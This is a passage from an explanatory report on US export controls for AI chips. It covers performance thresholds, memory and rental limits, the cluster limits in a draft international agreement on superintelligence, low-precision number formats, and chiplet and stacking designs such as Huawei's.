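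Engineers could partly compensate for the slower links. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and described the method in a December 2024 technical report. It set aside 20 of the 132 processor blocks on each chip to manage communication, and arranged the work so that chips computed on one batch of data while exchanging results from another. This reduced the chips' arithmetic capacity, but presumably by much less than regulators had hoped.

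By October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that chips outside its definition offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability." It removed link speed from that definition and adopted the current thresholds for TPP and density. It also rewrote the calculation because companies had complained that the 2022 notes allowed several ways of computing the rate.

Within weeks, the trade press had specifications for three new Nvidia chips, each fitted to a different part of the new table:

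| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Limit it stays under |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 and density of 3.2 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 |

Since link speed no longer counted under the new rule, Nvidia could give the H20 links of 900 gigabytes per second, the same as the H100's and more than twice as fast as the H800's. The rule did limit the performance it measured, so matching one H100 in training would take at least 6.7 H20s, whereas a single H800 had come close. But Nvidia was free to improve everything else, and it gave the H20 more and faster memory than the H100 had.

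### What the H20 can do

For the 30-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, memory bandwidth limits the H100 to 56 tokens a second for a single user. The H20 can generate 67, so it is 19 percent faster with 15 percent of the H100's TPP.

With more users, arithmetic eventually becomes the limit. If the conversations themselves took up no memory, the two chips would compare like this:

| Simultaneous users | H20, tokens per second | H100, tokens per second |
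|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 56 |
| 16 | 1,067 | 893 |
| 44 | 2,467 | 2,457 |
| 100 | 2,467 | 5,583 |
| 295 | 2,467 | 16,471 |

The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at 37 users, and the H100 outperforms it from about 45 users. This would make the H20 a poor choice for a busy service.

Real conversations take up memory, however, because the chip stores intermediate results for every earlier token and rereads them at each step. Users cannot share these results. In a typical recent model of this size, a conversation of 8,000 tokens needs about 2 gigabytes. Beside the model, the H20's 96 gigabytes of memory have room for 18 such conversations, and the H100's 80 gigabytes have room for 10. Each chip takes about 24 milliseconds to read its full memory once, so the H20 produces 750 tokens per second in total and the H100 about 420. Neither chip comes near its arithmetic limit in this case, and the H20,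 which falls outside the export rule, produces almost twice as many tokens as the H100.

The H20 loses its advantage when processing a prompt, because arithmetic speed is then the limit. An 8,000-token prompt would take the H100 at least half a second and the H20 more than three seconds. Operators can use faster chips to process prompts and H20s to generate the answers.

BIS wrote the 2023 thresholds to restrict training, when generating text seemed less important. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that produces a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. Such models generate far more tokens for each question. Developers also train them by having them attempt problems many times and reinforcing the successful attempts, so generation became a large part of training too. Both changes made the H20's strengths more valuable.

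### Limits on memory

BIS first restricted memory as a separate product in December 2024, when it added HBM to entry 3A090. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes this as one of the measures meant to delay both China's AI development and its chip industry. The rule covers HBM with a memory bandwidth density of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, calculated by dividing the bandwidth of a stack or package by its area.

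Stacked memory is far above this threshold and ordinary memory is far below it. A stack of HBM3, the generation in the H100, delivers about 819 gigabytes per second from roughly 121 square millimeters, or 6.8 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. A chip of GDDR6, a common memory for gaming cards, delivers 64 gigabytes per second from a 168-square-millimeter package, or about 0.4 per square millimeter. The definition applies to any DRAM that meets the number, whether or not it conforms to the industry standard for HBM, so renaming a stack or giving it a nonstandard connection would not exempt it.

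The HBM limit made it harder for Huawei to equip its own processors, but it did not affect the H20 because it exempts HBM packaged with a logic chip if the package's "dominant function" is processing. Without that exemption, the limit would have covered every AI processor with such memory, whatever its TPP. But a buyer could order HBM packaged with a minimal processor and then remove the memory. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that HBM had reached China this way, attached to simple logic dies with solder that melted at a low temperature.

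In April 2025, BIS imposed a license requirement on the H20 by writing to Nvidia, which it can do without publishing a rule. Nvidia disclosed the notice in a filing to investors. According to Nvidia, the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 stock and purchase commitments. That summer, the US government agreed to grant licenses for the H20 in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

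A requirement set by letter is quick to impose, but companies that did not receive the letter may not know the exact limit. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the limit on memory bandwidth was 1,400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's next products for China were within that limit. The RTX 6000D, a workstation card with GDDR memory instead of HBM, has a bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second, according to the same report. The RTX 5090 D already had an acceptable TPP, but its bandwidth was 1,792 gigabytes per second, and Nvidia replaced it with a version that has 1,344.

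Unlike the H800, these chips give up real performance. A card with a third of the H20's memory bandwidth would generate about 23 tokens per second for a single user of the 30-billion-parameter model. Buyers would prefer it only if it were cheap.

### The H200 rule of January 2026

The January 2026 rule also combines limits on arithmetic performance and memory bandwidth, this time to define which chip exports the United States might allow. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews license applications for China and Macau case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It names two qualifying chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, 15,824, but more memory bandwidth, at 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, less than half a percent below the limit, and a memory bandwidth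 of 6,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of 36,000 and a memory bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second.

Total DRAM bandwidth covers both HBM and conventional memory. If a chip reaches some of its memory through a link to other chips, that traffic must count toward either memory or interconnect bandwidth, so a designer can't keep it from being counted by moving memory out of the package. But the measure leaves out SRAM. Groq's 14 nm chip has a total DRAM bandwidth of zero because it keeps the whole model in SRAM. Its TPP of 6,000, from its 8-bit rate, still puts it in the top tier, but a slower chip of the same kind would fall below both an arithmetic limit and a memory limit.

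The January rule depends less on manufacturers' claims than the earlier rules did. A US-headquartered laboratory with no financial stake in the sale must examine every shipment in the United States, though it may test a sample of the chips. It confirms the TPP, memory bandwidth and capacity, and interconnect bandwidth. The exporter must also explain any change to the specifications since the model's launch, which makes it harder to sell an improved chip under an old name.

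A license for a qualifying chip can still be denied. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from them, and that the TPP sent to China is at most half the TPP that US customers have received of the same product. The customer must screen remote users. The favorable review applies only to shipments from the United States, so a chip sent to China from a warehouse elsewhere still faces a presumption of denial.

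Nine months earlier, BIS had stopped sales of a chip with slower memory and less than a sixth of the H200's TPP. No technical development in between explains the reversal. The definitions had become more complete, but the government had changed its mind about how much computing power it would let companies sell.

### What applies in December 2026

The November 2026 rule mainly changed where and for whom a license is required. Holland & Knight notes that it formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which had required a license for top-tier chips worldwide and which BIS had already declined to enforce. The new rule appears to keep the TPP and density thresholds from October 2023. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the new limit on data centers also uses entry 3A090 to identify chips, but excludes HBM sold separately.

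For a civilian buyer in China who is on no restricted list, the result by product is roughly this:

| Product | Treatment |
|---|---|
| B200 | License needed, presumption of denial |
| H200, shipped from the United States | License needed, case-by-case review if the conditions are met |
| H20 | License needed since the letter of April 2025; within the limits for case-by-case review |
| RTX 4090 | Notification, with 25 days for the government to object |
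| HBM sold separately | License needed, with a limited exception |
| V100 | No license under entry 3A090 |

### Why TPP multiplies by bit length

All these thresholds use TPP, which assumes that the value of an operation is proportional to the bit length of the numbers it uses. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number 16. Shorter numbers need smaller multiplying circuits and less data movement, so halving the length typically doubles the rate at which a chip processes them. The H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits, so its TPP is the same at both lengths, apart from rounding. The B200 adds a 4-bit mode at twice its 8-bit rate, and its TPP is 36,000 in all three formats.

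Multiplying by bit length therefore offsets the speed a chip gains by using fewer bits. Under a limit on operations per second alone, adding a 4-bit mode would quadruple a chip's rating even if no customer used it. The offset is not always exact. Nvidia designed the Blackwell Ultra, the B200's successor, to work three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, so its 4-bit TPP is one and a half times its 8-bit TPP. The rule handles such differences by requiring the highest value.

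The weighting counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one. That is appropriate for tasks that need 16 bits, but a growing share of AI work doesn't. OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025 with most of its parameters in a 4-bit format. A chip that supports both formats and has a TPP just below 4,800 can perform about 300 trillion operations per second on a model that needs 16 bits, and about 1,200 trillion on one that works with 4. The threshold has not changed since 2022, but software improvements have increased the amount of useful work that a chip below it can do.

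Memory limits weaken in the same way. At 4 bits per parameter, the 30-billion-parameter model shrinks from 60 to 15 gigabytes, and the H20 can read it 267 times a second. The H20 has no 4-bit arithmetic, but it can expand the parameters to 8 or 16 bits after reading them, so it still benefits from the smaller model.

Training tolerates low precision less well than inference does, because it adds up many tiny corrections that rounding can erase. DeepSeek still did most of V3's matrix multiplication at 8 bits. In 2025, Nvidia researchers reported training a 12-billion-parameter model largely at 4 bits, with accuracy close to that of an 8-bit version. The model is small by current standards, so the result does not show that 4 bits are enough for the largest models.

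### Shared scaling factors

Four-bit numbers work as well as they do because groups of them share a scaling factor. In the MXFP4 format, which gpt-oss uses, each group has 32 numbers and one 8-bit scaling factor. Each number can take only a few values, such as 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, or their negatives, but the scaling factor multiplies every number in the group, so one group can represent values around a thousandth and the next values around a hundred. Each group takes up 32 × 4 + 8 = 136 bits, or 4.25 bits per number.

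TPP uses the bit length of the numbers that enter the multiplication. The chip multiplies the 4-bit values, adds up the results for the group and then applies the scaling factors. The bit length is therefore 4, and the calculation leaves out the scaling factors, which are about 6 percent of the data. Nvidia's own format uses groups of 16, which raises the omission to about 11 percent. These omissions are small, and the shared factors affect TPP more by improving accuracy. Without them, a designer would need more bits for the same quality, and each of the chip's rated operations would count for more toward TPP.

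### Weights of −1, 0 and 1

The assumption that AI chips multiply numbers may not always hold. In 2024, a Microsoft group presented BitNet b1.58, a language model in which every weight, or learned parameter, in the main matrices is −1, 0 or 1. The name comes from the roughly 1.58 bits of information that three possible values can carry. Multiplying an 8-bit number, the other input to the calculation, by one of these weights means adding it, subtracting it or skipping it, so a chip built for these models would need adders but no multipliers.

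Avoiding multiplication could save a lot of energy and circuit area. Mark Horowitz of Stanford estimated in 2014 that, on a 45 nm process, an 8-bit multiplication takes about seven times the energy and eight times the circuit area of an 8-bit addition. Total energy use and area would shrink by less, because the chip still has to add up the results and fetch data from memory.

It is unclear how to calculate such a chip's TPP. Its maker could claim that it performs no multiply-accumulates and so has a TPP of zero. BIS could answer that adding or subtracting a number is the same as multiplying it by 1 or −1 and accumulating the result. Each addition would then count at 8 bits, the length of the longer input, and the chip could reach a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second. BIS has the better argument, because the note defines the computation by the formula D = A × B + C and does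 not mention a particular circuit.

So far this matters little, because the published ternary models are small. The one Microsoft released in 2025 has 2 billion parameters and performs about as well as ordinary models of that size. Nobody has shown publicly that the method works for a model hundreds of times larger. A developer would also have to train the model this way from the start to get the full benefit.

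### Looking up the answer

Table lookup goes further by replacing groups of operations with stored results. Suppose a model's weights are all −1 or 1, and a chip has to multiply four inputs by four weights and add the products. The four weights can form only 16 patterns, so the chip calculates the answer for each pattern once and stores it in a small table. A large matrix may have thousands of rows that use the same four inputs. For each row, the chip uses the four weights as an address, reads the answer from the table and adds it to the row's total.

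One lookup and one addition replace four multiply-accumulates. If BIS counted only the additions, the chip's TPP would be a quarter that of a conventional chip with the same output. Larger groups would save more, but each extra weight doubles the size of the table. If the weights have several bits, the chip has to repeat the process for each bit, which cancels much of the saving.

The technique already runs in software on ordinary processors, and researchers have designed circuits for it. A company selling such a chip would probably advertise the number of conventional operations it replaces, because customers would want to compare it with Nvidia's products. BIS assumes a chip runs at the highest rate its manufacturer claims, so it could use that number. A company that designs chips for its own data centers does not advertise them, so officials would have to decide from the circuit how many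 multiplications a lookup should count as.

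## Limits on the number of chips and total computing power

A limit on each chip's performance does not restrict how many chips a buyer can acquire. Eight Nvidia V100s have about the same rated arithmetic speed as one H100, and the AI-chip entry does not cover the V100. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a performance density limit that covers small modern chips, but a buyer with enough space and electricity can still install V100s in large numbers.

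### Adding up different chips

US rules add up the total processing performance (TPP) of chips instead of counting them, because a count would treat a V100 and a B200 as equal even though the B200 has 18 times the rated speed. BIS calls this sum aggregate TPP. The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) uses the H100-equivalent as its unit, which is a TPP of 15,824.

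| Chip | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2,000 | 0.13 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 0.15 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 1.00 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 1.32 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 2.28 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 3.41 |

The number format used to calculate TPP can change how many chips it takes to exceed a limit. The B300, a Blackwell Ultra chip, has a TPP of 54,000 in its 4-bit mode and 36,000 at 8 bits, the same as the B200's. US rules use the highest value, so four racks of 72 B300s each exceed 12 million TPP. Using the 8-bit value, it would take five racks.

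The draft agreement defines an H100-equivalent as either 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second or a TPP of 15,824. The two measures are equivalent for the H100 itself, but Groq's 14 nm chip is much faster at 8 bits than at 16. It counts as 0.19 H100-equivalents by its 16-bit speed and 0.38 by its TPP, so 16 H100-equivalents could mean 84 of these chips or 42. Google's first tensor processing unit would count as zero by the 16-bit measure, because it works only with integers and the agreement states that measure in floating-point numbers, which can represent fractions. The agreement's definition of a cluster adds up the TPP of each chip, which suggests that TPP should decide such cases.

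Converted into H100s, the main limits are very far apart. The last column of this table shows how long the H100s would need for 10²⁴ operations, the agreement's ceiling for a training run, if they worked as one cluster at half their rated 8-bit speed:

| Limit | TPP | H100s | Time to 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, one country | 790,000,000 | About 50,000 | 6 hours |
| AI Diffusion Rule, one small buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 | 7 days |
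| November 2026 rule | 12,000,000 | 758 | 15 days |
| Draft agreement | 253,184 | 16 | 2 years |

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes its three tiers of countries. Companies from the United States and 18 partner countries could obtain advanced chips fairly freely in those countries, while BIS would presumptively deny exports to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Every other country got an allocation of 790 million TPP, which its government could double by giving the United States certain assurances. BIS would normally approve applications until a country had used up its allocation, and refuse them afterwards.

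Small buyers outside the embargoed countries could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a license. Exporters had to ship directly to the final recipient, but Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) notes that they could split the amount into any number of shipments. The White House said these orders would not count toward the buyers' country's allocation. Thirty buyers in one country who each took the maximum would therefore have brought in 807 million TPP in a year, more than the country's allocation.

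The rule let large cloud companies from partner countries apply for an authorization with no fixed total. These companies could place at most 25 percent of their AI computing power in middle-tier countries and at most 7 percent in any one of them. US companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. Because the limits are percentages, the amount a company can place in a country grows with its total computing power. For an operator with a million H100-equivalents, 7 percent is 70,000, more than a whole country's basic allocation.

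BIS announced in May 2025, shortly before companies had to start complying, that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. As a result, nobody knows whether officials could have kept accurate accounts for more than a hundred countries.

### Renting more than 12 million TPP

The November 2026 rule limits how much computing power a company can rent if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Before the rule, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could apparently still rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this to the rapid growth of chip imports into Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand.

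The limit of 12 million aggregate TPP applies to the computing power that a data center provides to restricted companies, not to its total capacity. A data center with 100,000 H100s that rents 700 of them to Chinese customers stays below the limit, while one with 1,000 that rents 800 to them exceeds it. Katten describes the limit as covering computing power provided to "a" restricted company, whereas WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as covering the total provided to restricted companies. If two unrelated Chinese customers each rented 500 H100s, the data center would exceed the limit only on WilmerHale's reading.

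An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting chips among several buildings and pooling them over any kind of network. It is less clear whether a restricted company could rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators, because the test concerns links between the data centers and not the customer's total. WilmerHale also describes aggregate TPP as a sum over advanced chips and listed equipment. If that is right, a data center full of V100s would have an aggregate TPP of zero, and the quantity limit would have the same gap as the per-chip limit.

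BIS also applies a percentage test, which it derives from an October 2023 rule requiring a license for chips "for an entity" with a restricted headquarters or parent. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now maintains that the rule has always covered chips for data centers where a restricted company uses more than half of the computing power. A site with 400 H100s that rents 240 to a Chinese company is below 12 million TPP but fails this test.

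The new limit still applies after the chips arrive. If an operator starts renting more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a license, even if somebody else imported the chips. Operators who already provide this much have 90 days to get a license. The rule exempts computing power used only for systems that recommend products or content, if the exporter files a report. It does not cover data centers in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported.

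WilmerHale calls the limit "notably low", as it is less than half of the Diffusion Rule's exception for small buyers. It is still enough to train a capable model. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3 on H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s at the precisions it used. The same training would take 758 H100s about five months. But leading AI companies use clusters of 100,000 chips or more. The limit therefore fits a policy of keeping Chinese companies behind the leaders much better than one of keeping them from training advanced models at all.

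It is also unclear, according to WilmerHale, whether BIS has legal authority for every part of the new rule. BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity was a service outside its export regulations, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over such rentals but that Congress has not passed.

### Why 16 H100s

The draft agreement's limit is about 47 times lower than the US one because it serves a different purpose. Its authors want to prevent anyone from secretly completing a banned training run, so they started from how many operations an unmonitored cluster could perform. Their calculation assumes that 16 H100s run at half their rated 8-bit speed:

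16 × 1,979 trillion × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) = 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or two years

The same cluster would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations, the level at which the agreement begins to require approval and monitoring. An owner could therefore do small, permitted training runs without inspectors, but would need two years for a banned one.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calls these assumptions realistic but optimistic. DeepSeek's figures for V3 imply that its chips ran at only about 15 percent of their rated 8-bit speed, and at that rate 16 H100s would need more than six years. A regulator has good reason to assume the faster speed, because an evader might be more efficient than DeepSeek.

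Shorter number formats weaken the cluster limit, because it gives a 4-bit operation a quarter of the weight of a 16-bit one, while the training ceiling counts each as one operation. Seven B200s are just within 16 H100-equivalents, and at half their rated 4-bit speed they would reach 10²⁴ operations in one year, instead of the two years needed with 8-bit training. It is uncertain how much a model would learn from training at 4 bits.

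The time calculation alone would favor an even lower limit, but small clusters are hard to find. The authors compared how quickly a cluster could reach the ceiling with how quickly governments could register all clusters of that size:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Target for registration | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Probably easy |
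| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Very difficult |

The target dates for finding clusters of 10,000 chips or fewer leave an owner about as much time as a banned training run would take. Satellites and electricity records help find large sites, while finding small ones requires sales records, informants and sting operations. The agreement gives governments 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit, so governments that kept to the target dates would miss this deadline for the smallest clusters.

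Cost was another consideration. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so few private individuals would exceed the limit. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions that the authority running the agreement might later have to lower the limit, for example to eight.

### Training across many small sites

A limit on cluster size also has to define when chips belong to the same cluster. The agreement treats them as one networked cluster if any of these conditions holds:

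- They are in the same place.
- The connections between separate machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second.
- Somebody has networked them to work on a task together.

The figure of 25 gigabits per second was chosen because almost no home or office has an internet connection that fast. AI chips in a data center communicate much faster. An H100's links to neighboring chips carry 900 gigabytes (7,200 gigabits) per second.

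Slow connections used to be a serious obstacle to training. In the usual method, each chip works on part of the data and exchanges its corrections to the model with all the other chips after every step. Newer algorithms let each site take many steps on its own copy of the model before it exchanges anything. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), such algorithms reduce communication between chips by a factor of a thousand or more. The paper distinguishes distributed training, where a developer uses several data centers, from decentralized training, where many contributors pool their hardware.

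Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents in this way, though nobody knows whether the method can scale to the largest models. One of these start-ups, Prime Intellect, trained its INTELLECT-1 model on a trillion tokens in 2024. That took roughly 6 × 10²² operations, about a sixteenth of the agreement's ceiling.

The agreement already prohibited a secret run of this kind, since chips that work on a task together count as one cluster regardless of connection speed. But the prohibition was hard to enforce, because an inspector who found a site with fewer than 16 H100-equivalents would have no evidence of a violation, and the owner could deny that the site was connected to any other.

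In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* announced a further limit for this reason. A cluster now also needs monitoring if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, which is the amount in 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. This restricts how much of a model each unregistered site can hold during training.

The memory limit mainly affects chips with a lot of memory relative to their arithmetic speed. Under the computing limit alone, an owner could have had 106 unregistered H20s, with about 10,000 gigabytes of memory in total. The memory limit reduces that number to 13. It also reduces the number of H200s allowed from 16 to nine, even though an H200 has the same TPP as an H100. MIRI's announcement refers to high-bandwidth memory, but the agreement's text covers "accelerator memory", which would presumably include the cheaper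 kind used on gaming cards.

MIRI expects the change to make secret training considerably more expensive and to require many more sites. More sites mean more purchases, more technicians and more people who might report the operation. The estimate comes from a review of published experiments and a computer simulation that extrapolates from them to larger networks than anyone has tried. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a paper from a workshop at the ICML machine-learning conference, describes this work and recommends memory limits together with chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblower protection.

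Less memory per site clearly makes an evader's task harder, but only experiments with large models could show how much harder. MIRI's estimate is also for models about as large as today's leading ones, which would take tens of thousands of sites to train. A run only slightly above 10²⁴ operations would need far fewer sites, and fewer people would know about it.

### Better algorithms, hidden chips and ordinary owners

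Algorithmic progress weakens any fixed limit on computing power. The draft agreement cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To restrict the same abilities, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to drop to about five after one year and about two after two years. After three years, a single H100 would exceed it. The draft agreement suggests that lowering the limit from 16 to eight might be necessary, but this would offset less than eight months of progress.

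Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the necessary operations by a factor of about seven. The proposal therefore includes a ban on research into more efficient training, though its authors concede that such a ban is controversial and normally a bad idea. The chip limit would probably stop working within a few years without the ban, but enforcing the ban would require inspectors to monitor thousands of researchers as well as chips.

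The US rule depends less on stopping research. A Chinese company that rents 758 H100s will be able to train better models each year, but so will its competitors, and the largest training runs have been growing by a factor of four to five a year. A fixed limit therefore becomes a smaller fraction of the computing power that the leading companies use.

Hidden chips are a more immediate problem for the agreement. Its drafters estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, enough for at least 6,000 clusters of 16 chips. Ansari cites a broader objection from Mueller, who argues that AI computing is just distributed computing, so governing it would require controlling all networked computers. That overstates the problem for now, because most of the world's AI computing power is in large data centers that are easy to find. But Ansari warns that if distributed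 training keeps improving, governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect the largest training runs.

A lower limit would make hiding chips harder, but it would also affect more ordinary owners. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents would not affect gamers, since it takes 48 RTX 4090s to exceed it. But a small company or university department could exceed it with a single server, since eight B200s count as 18 H100-equivalents. The owner would have to register the server, give two weeks' notice before moving any chips and keep broken ones until an inspector certified their destruction. The authors expect most small clusters to end up in monitored facilities, where the owners could still use them over a network. They consider this acceptable because many companies already rent computing power that way. This arrangement would be much harder for a hospital or a defense contractor that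 keeps its own server because its data must not leave the building.

The US rule puts no such burden on people who own a few chips, but it requires suppliers and data centers to identify their customers and those customers' owners. Katten advises operators to track how much computing power each group of related customers rents across all linked sites, and to watch for resellers who do not disclose their clients. It also advises banks to check compliance before they finance a data center. A large cloud company probably has staff for this work, but a small one may find it cheaper to turn away any customer whose ownership is hard to trace.

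## Chiplets, stacking and larger systems

A designer who can't get smaller transistors can still use more transistors. Lithography limits the size of a die, so the extra transistors have to go on other dies, which can be placed beside the first, bonded on top of it or installed in another machine connected by a fast link. Huawei uses all three methods. Cerebras instead makes one chip from a whole wafer.

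### Several dies in one package

Splitting a processor into chiplets saves silicon, because a defect that would ruin one large die ruins only a small one. If defects fall at random, the share of working dies is roughly

yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

For a processor with 800 square millimeters of silicon, made as one die or as four, the formula gives:

| Defects per cm² | Yield, one 800 mm² die | Yield, each 200 mm² die | Silicon per working processor, one die | Silicon per working processor, four dies |
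|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 82% | 1,780 mm² | 980 mm² |
| 0.3 | 9% | 55% | 8,820 mm² | 1,460 mm² |

Four small dies need 45 percent less silicon than one large die on the process with fewer defects, and 83 percent less on the process with more. Splitting a chip therefore helps most where yields are poor, as they seem to be at SMIC. The formula somewhat overstates the saving, because manufacturers switch off damaged parts of large dies and sell the rest, and because assembly causes further losses.

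Chiplets also spread the cost of design across products. Jin, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Mozart*, note that designing a 5 nm chip often costs more than $100 million, and look for a small set of dies that companies could combine into many different accelerators. In their simulations, eight types of chiplet cut energy use by 43.5 percent compared with conventional accelerators built from identical parts, although the saving for language models in data centers was only 15 to 19 percent. They also note that four small square dies have twice the total edge of one large square die with the same total area, which leaves more room for memory connections. That gain depends on the layout, because if the four dies are packed into a square, half of their edges face each other and the outer edge is only as long as the large die's.

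The main limit is the bandwidth between dies. Nvidia's B200 consists of two dies that exchange 10 terabytes per second, more than the 8 terabytes per second they get from memory, so software can treat them as one processor. Huawei's Ascend 910C also joins two dies, each a 910B, according to BestHub. Huawei engineers reported in a 2025 paper that the bandwidth between these dies is 540 gigabytes per second, about a third of what each die gets from its own memory. Programs for the 910C must therefore keep most data on the die that uses it. TechPowerUp puts the 910C at 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 2,500 trillion for the Blackwell processor in Nvidia's GB200 system.

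A node limit applies equally to the 910C and the 910B, because their dies are made on the same process. Rules based on transistor count or TPP do distinguish them, because the 910C's second die doubles both. Its TPP is about 12,480, four fifths of an H100's. Performance density stays the same, since the area also doubles. Under a limit on aggregate TPP, the total is the same whether or not the dies share a package.

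A designer could exploit this by leaving each small die in its own package and joining the packages on a circuit board. Peng (2025), in *Methodologies and Architectures for AI Inference Hardware*, simulated a similar system that spreads a language model over the on-chip memory of many small dies, and found that costs were lowest with dies under 200 square millimeters. A 200-square-millimeter die at 7 nm has about 18 billion transistors by WikiChip's estimate, which is below the foundry rule's limit of 30 billion. If it had the same rated speed per square millimeter as Nvidia's 7 nm A100, its TPP would be about 1,200, below every threshold in the AI-chip entry. Thirteen such dies would have a combined TPP close to that of an H100. Nobody has built Peng's design, and it is meant only for inference.

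### Dies bonded face to face

Stacking two dies shortens the wires between circuits that would otherwise lie millimeters apart. In hybrid bonding, the manufacturer polishes two silicon surfaces with exposed copper pads and presses them together until the copper fuses, without solder. The number of connections depends on the pitch, the distance from one pad to the next:

connections per mm² = (1,000 ÷ pitch in micrometers)²

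| Product or process | Pitch | Connections per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's first stacked cache; Intel's first generation | 9 µm | 12,300 |
| TSMC's roadmap for 2025 | 6 µm | 27,800 |
| Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro, by Huawei's account | 1.5 µm | 444,000 |

Huawei introduced the Kirin 9050 Pro, a phone processor, in a folding phone on September 7, 2026. It is the first product with what Huawei calls LogicFolding, which spreads a single block of circuitry over two dies. Tingbo He, who runs Huawei's chip business, set out the reasoning in May. *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (He, 2026) proposes that the industry measure progress by how long signals take rather than by how small transistors are.

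Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (2026) describes a teardown by the Chinese review channel Geekerwan, which found two dies of just over 120 square millimeters bonded face to face. Most of the arithmetic circuits are on the upper die, with their caches beneath them. Connections spaced 1.5 micrometers apart over that area would number about 53 million, which fits Huawei's figure of roughly 50 million. Only 10 to 15 percent of the connections carry signals.

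Huawei reports that the chip's AI circuits do the same work as before with 66 percent less power, but they run at a 63 percent lower clock speed and take up two and a half times as much silicon. Many slow circuits use less power than a few fast ones because they work at a lower voltage, so a larger flat die would have achieved part of the same saving. Lower voltage also helps explain the processor cores' power saving. According to TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*, Huawei lowered the core voltage from 1.1 to 0.9 volts, which alone would cut switching power by a third. Huawei claims a saving of 41 percent for its fast cores. Shorter wires may have made the lower voltage possible, but outsiders can't yet separate the two effects.

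Huawei also claims a density of 238 million transistors per square millimeter, up from 155 million in its previous chip. It gets this number by counting the transistors in both layers over the area of one. Each layer averages 119 million, which is less than the previous, single-layer chip had. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, measured SMIC's N+3 process under an electron microscope and found 113.4 million by a standard measure, slightly more than TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process. Companies with better transistors can also stack them. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that AMD's MI450X accelerator would reach 460 million in 2026 if counted Huawei's way, while Huawei's target for 2031 is 295 million.

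Yield and heat limit the technique. The cheapest way to bond dies is to join two whole wafers and cut them afterwards, but this can attach a good die to a bad one. If 70 percent of the dies on each wafer work, only 49 percent of the stacks do. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟 9050 Pro 裸片显微照首曝* that the two dies in Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro are identical in size, as wafer bonding normally requires. Huawei puts the chip only in its most expensive phones, which leads an analyst quoted in the article to guess that yields are still low.

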